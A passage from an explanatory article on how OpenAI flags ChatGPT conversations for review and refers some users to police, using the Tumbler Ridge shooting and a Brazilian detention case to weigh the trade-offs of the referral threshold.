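1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, then dismisses it, bans the user or passes the case on.
3. Staff investigate the most serious cases in more depth, using structured criteria and sometimes the advice of mental health and behavioural experts.
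4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI used an earlier version of this process before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home and six people at a local school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Staff then reviewed it but, according to the letter, did not find the credible and imminent planning that the company required for a referral.

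The detector had therefore worked, and a person had read the alarm. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the company had also considered referring the case to the police. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes a lawsuit, filed in September 2026, in which the province alleges that the reviewers judged the risk credible and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leadership declined. OpenAI had not yet responded to the complaint. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police.

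The ban did little to stop the attacker from using ChatGPT. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for recognising banned users had missed. In the cost rule, the suspension had a small *e*. It may also have made the danger harder to see, because OpenAI could no longer connect new conversations with the ones that had raised the alarm.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for referral, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account today. The change seems reasonable, since a person planning an attack doesn't need to explain the whole plan to a chatbot. It also makes the decision depend more on judgement and less on a list, which could help with unfamiliar threats.

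But the right threshold depends on how many other people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, which one terrible miss can't show. Suppose one in 500 such accounts belongs to someone who will carry out an attack. Referring all of them to the police would mean 499 wrongful referrals for every attacker, and the cost rule would favour this if a missed attack were more than 499 times as bad as a wrongful referral. Many people would accept that if a referral meant a visit from an officer, but fewer would if it meant weeks in jail. Wider reporting may also discourage people from discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

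A Brazilian case shows how serious the consequences of a referral can be. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer whose messages to ChatGPT over a two-month period allegedly included plans to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI provided only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to an innocent man's detention. The missing replies matter either way, because the rest of a conversation can change how a message reads.

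OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of the year, or about 700 a day. Reviewers can often recognise an abusive image from the image alone, whereas a referral about violence usually requires them to predict what someone will do.

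OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo points out that the company has not said how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to including those figures. Even a complete list of outcomes would leave some uncertainty, because when police intervene early, nobody can be sure an attack would have happened. The most useful comparison would be with the cases OpenAI reviewed but decided not to refer.
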